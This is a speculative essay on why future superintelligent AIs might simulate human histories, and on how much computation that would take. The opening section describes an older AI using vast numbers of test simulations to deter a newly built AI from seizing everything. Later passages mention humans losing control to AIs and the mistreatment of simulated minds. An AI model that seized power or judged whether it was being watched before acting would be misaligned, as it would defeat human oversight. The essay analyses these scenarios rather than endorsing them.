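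An AI could also use simulations to influence a rival. A newly built AI might be unable to tell whether its world was real or a test set up by an older AI. If the older AI runs $n$ tests for every real case, the newcomer's chance of being in the real one is $1/(n+1)$. If seizing everything in the real world would be worth a million units to the newcomer, and the older AI gives it one unit for restraint in each test, restraint has the higher expected value when $n$ is more than a million.

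Turchin and colleagues suggest that such a scheme might need trillions of simulations. In their version, a benevolent AI uses it to protect humans, but an AI that cared only about gold could use it to protect its gold. The tests would include simulated humans because the newcomer would expect to see its makers.

Diminishing returns matter less here, because the tests' effect depends on how many there are, not on what the older AI learns from them. But the newcomer can't see the other tests and has to infer that they probably exist. An older AI that could create that belief without running the tests would save a great deal of computing power.

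### Respect for the past

An AI might also simulate humans because it is interested in where it came from. If AI principals descend from assistants trained on human writing, some could inherit our interest in ancestors. Turchin and colleagues discuss simulations that would use surviving records to bring back the dead, and note that one successful run would be enough.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone in the future will be very interested in us. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. That is reasonable evidence about human curiosity, but weaker evidence about an AI that studied history to prepare for a rival. People also spend some money on historic sites and endangered species that are of no practical use to them, so AIs with only a weak interest in us might still simulate some humans.

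Respect for humans could also be a reason not to simulate them. An accurate re-creation of the past would include its wars and diseases. If the simulated people had experiences, running it would be mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated minds, on an enormous scale. Turchin and colleagues expect most benevolent AIs to avoid this, so such simulations would be run mainly by AIs that didn't care about suffering. They think a benevolent AI might still run one if it could switch off people's experiences during intense pain.

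### Are humans the right thing to study?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people are rarely the most efficient means to an end. Involving them in the design of a power plant would only slow a superintelligence down. In chess, a human and an AI together now play worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a range of opinions, it could design many kinds of AI mind, which would be more varied than humans and use less energy.

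They also criticise how people tend to reach the opposite view, by starting with an outcome they like and then looking for a reason an AI might want it. A fairer method is to start with the gold and look for the cheapest way to get more.

This argument is directed against the hope that an AI would keep living people happy and free. It works equally well against simulating humans as workers or advisers, and Turchin and colleagues agree that simulating people to solve scientific problems would probably be inefficient. The argument is weaker against simulating humans to study them, because an AI that wants to know what humans would have built can't find out by designing a different kind of mind.

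But the AI may have little reason to study humans in particular. It could learn about AIs by studying the ones that already exist, which would take far fewer resources. It could study animals to learn about evolution, or design new life forms to test a specific hypothesis. One reply is that human history is important evidence about what aliens are like and couldn't be replaced if lost. That is a good reason to keep the records, but the AI could do so with few resources and without simulating anyone.

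An AI would learn the most about other superintelligences from simulating humans if a species' politics, caution and writing have a lasting effect on the AI it builds. If all superintelligences end up behaving in similar ways, the AI can predict ones it hasn't met from general principles. If an AI's goals come mostly from accidents of training, simulating the training would be more useful than simulating the people who ordered it.

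Even then, most of the simulations would probably be of other species, since most strangers wouldn't have human makers. Human history would be useful mainly for testing the simulator before relying on it to simulate aliens, because the AI would already know how that history turned out. Testing might take thousands of runs, but it wouldn't require simulating humans forever.

### Could it find the answer without running anything?

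It is possible to learn what a program does without running it. For example, a programmer can prove that a short program for adding up a list will stop and give the right total for any finite list. The same reasoning shows that the program would never stop on a list that loops back on itself. Chip designers already use proofs like this to check parts of their designs, and a superintelligence could presumably apply them to much larger systems.

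An AI would also rarely need to know everything another system will do. A person can choose a chess program by knowing that it follows the rules and wins, without knowing all its future moves. Similarly, the gold-seeking AI needs to know whether a stranger is likely to attack, which is a much narrower question than how every member of the species that built the stranger lived.

No general method can predict the output of every program faster than running it. This is less of a problem for software than it sounds, because programmers choose programs they can understand. Human brains did not evolve to be easy to understand, so the success of proofs in engineering is only modest evidence that an AI could predict people by analysis.

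*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) gives another reason to expect some simulation. Even a superintelligence would have far too little computing power to predict a society exactly from fundamental physics, so it would have to approximate, and simulations are often good for that. But Saad also estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is about a 15% chance that humans will lose control to AIs that decide not to run them on a large scale.

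I think an AI would most likely use a mixture of methods. It could rule out most possibilities through analysis, predict routine behaviour with statistical models, and simulate people only where those methods gave no clear answer.

### Can a simpler model replace people?

*AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence seeking knowledge would keep living humans because no model could fully replace them. The essay relies partly on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a program that produces a million random digits usually can't be much shorter than the digits themselves. If human lives are like the random digits, a complete description of a life might be as long as a full record of everything that happened in it.

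The essay also suggests that human society may be computationally irreducible, meaning that you can only find out what it will do by going through every step. Its last argument is about chaos, and its example is that predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing next to it.

Even if all of this is true of exact predictions, approximate ones could still be useful. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. Under rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white.

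The resulting pattern looks random, but a solid run of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new run of three or more ever forms. A run of 30 is therefore gone after 15 steps whatever the cells around it do, so someone who cares only about long runs can ignore everything else.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarser rules that correctly describe blocks of cells in the 256 simplest automata, and found them for 240, including rule 110, which is known to be irreducible. They couldn't tell whether the other 16 had no coarser rule or whether finding one would just take more computing power.

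This shows that irreducibility alone doesn't establish the essay's conclusion. An AI might predict fairly well whether governments will race to build AI even if it can't predict what each of their citizens will say. It doesn't prove that human history has a useful summary, because people are far more complicated than rows of cells, and the simplest description of rule 110 shows little more than that one pattern of five cells never comes back.

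Chaos makes an exact simulation of one history less useful for predicting aliens. If a chance remark could change which AI a civilization builds, the simulation would show only what happened in that history. The aliens would have had different accidents, which the AI can't observe. It would learn more from many approximate simulations that showed how often each outcome occurs, much as weather forecasters run a model repeatedly from slightly different starting points.

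AIs might still need living humans to calibrate the simulator, as a commenter on *AI Needs Us?* points out, but perhaps only until it worked. Another commenter objects that the essay's reasoning would justify almost anything. For example, the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, but that doesn't mean a superintelligence would turn the world into computers to calculate it.

### How these simulations would differ from commercial ones

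Turchin and colleagues suggest two of this table's figures for AIs' own motives, trillions and a single run. The other entries for those motives are inferences from the arguments above.

| Purpose | How many | How detailed | How long each lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a shop's service agent | Thousands of conversations per product | A short instruction and the conversation so far | Minutes |
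| Predicting other AIs | Perhaps millions of histories, mostly of other species | Careful models of the people who shape the AI, rough ones of everyone else | Decades, until the AI's goals are clear |
| Making a new AI doubt that its world is real | Possibly trillions | Enough to convince a capable AI | Until the new AI has made its choice |
| Bringing back the dead | One, or a few | Enough to re-create particular people | Whole lives or longer |

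Commercial tests could easily outnumber simulated histories, but each history would contain far more human life. In the earlier example, sellers ran 7.4 billion conversations a year. At five minutes each, that is about 70,000 years of conversation. A single simulated century with 10 billion people would contain a trillion years of life, about 14 million times as much.

An AI might not need to simulate a whole history in full detail. Engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule, and comments under *Our Reality* suggest modelling only the main decision-makers in full. The AI could also save a simulation at a point where the outcome is uncertain and run it forward many times from there, as testers have done with conversations between shops and simulated customers. Most of its simulations might then cover a few thousand people for a few months. If the rougher models of people had no experiences,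 they wouldn't count towards Bostrom's total.

Simulations run to predict other AIs would probably end soon after their inhabitants built an AI, because the simulator would have its answer and continuing would require a great deal of computing power. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, point out that whoever runs a simulation also has to carry out every calculation made by the computers inside it. A simulated civilization with powerful computers could therefore require vastly more computing power than one without them. Turchin and colleagues likewise expect most kinds of simulation to end within a few hundred years, except those that bring back the dead.

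### How a tiny share could still be a large number

Even if a large civilization spent only a tiny part of its resources on research on humans, it could simulate a great many people. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard estimate that physics allows about $10^{50}$ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. At a billionth of that rate, a computer with the mass of a human brain (1.4 kilograms) could run about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ brains in real time, at $10^{16}$ operations per second each.

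Let $B$ be the number of years of human thought that a computer can simulate in one year, $f$ the fraction of its time that goes to simulated histories, and $H$ the years of human life in each history. If simulating people's surroundings costs $C$ times as much as simulating their minds, the number of histories per year is

$$N = \frac{B f}{H (1 + C)}$$

For the brain-sized computer, $B$ is $1.4 \times 10^{25}$. Suppose it uses a billionth of its time to simulate centuries with 10 billion people in each, so $H$ is a trillion. If the surroundings took no computation, it could run 14,000 of these histories a year. If the surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as the minds, it could run 14 a year.

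Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but the conclusion doesn't depend on getting close to the limits of physics. Computers a trillion times less efficient could do the same work with a trillion times the mass, roughly that of half a cubic kilometre of rock. An AI that had spread to other stars could use far more mass than that.

The energy needed to simulate the humans' surroundings is a more serious uncertainty. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated that just storing a description of the Earth down to the smallest scale in physics would take as much energy as all the stars in a globular cluster would release if converted entirely into energy. Storing a coarser Earth, detailed enough to match existing measurements of neutrinos passing through the planet, would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two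 minutes. But Vazza concludes that running even this version at a useful speed is impossible in a universe like ours.

*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* replies that this misses the basic premise of Bostrom's argument, that a simulator could leave out most of the physical world and fill in details when someone looked. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think this could still take a lot of computation. Human senses take in limited information, but working out what they should receive could be very hard, just as chess is hard even though a game can end in only three ways.

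Their objection is strongest if the simulated people must never notice a mistake. An AI that only wanted to predict what those people would build could tolerate mistakes that didn't affect the result, or edit the mistakes out of people's memories. That should make $C$ much smaller than in Vazza's calculation, although nobody has a good estimate of $C$.

Interest in the past might also fade as an AI civilization grew older. If the fraction of computing power spent on human history, $f$, halved every time total computing power doubled, the number of simulations per year would stay the same. If interest kept fading after the civilization ran out of matter to turn into computers, that number would start to fall.
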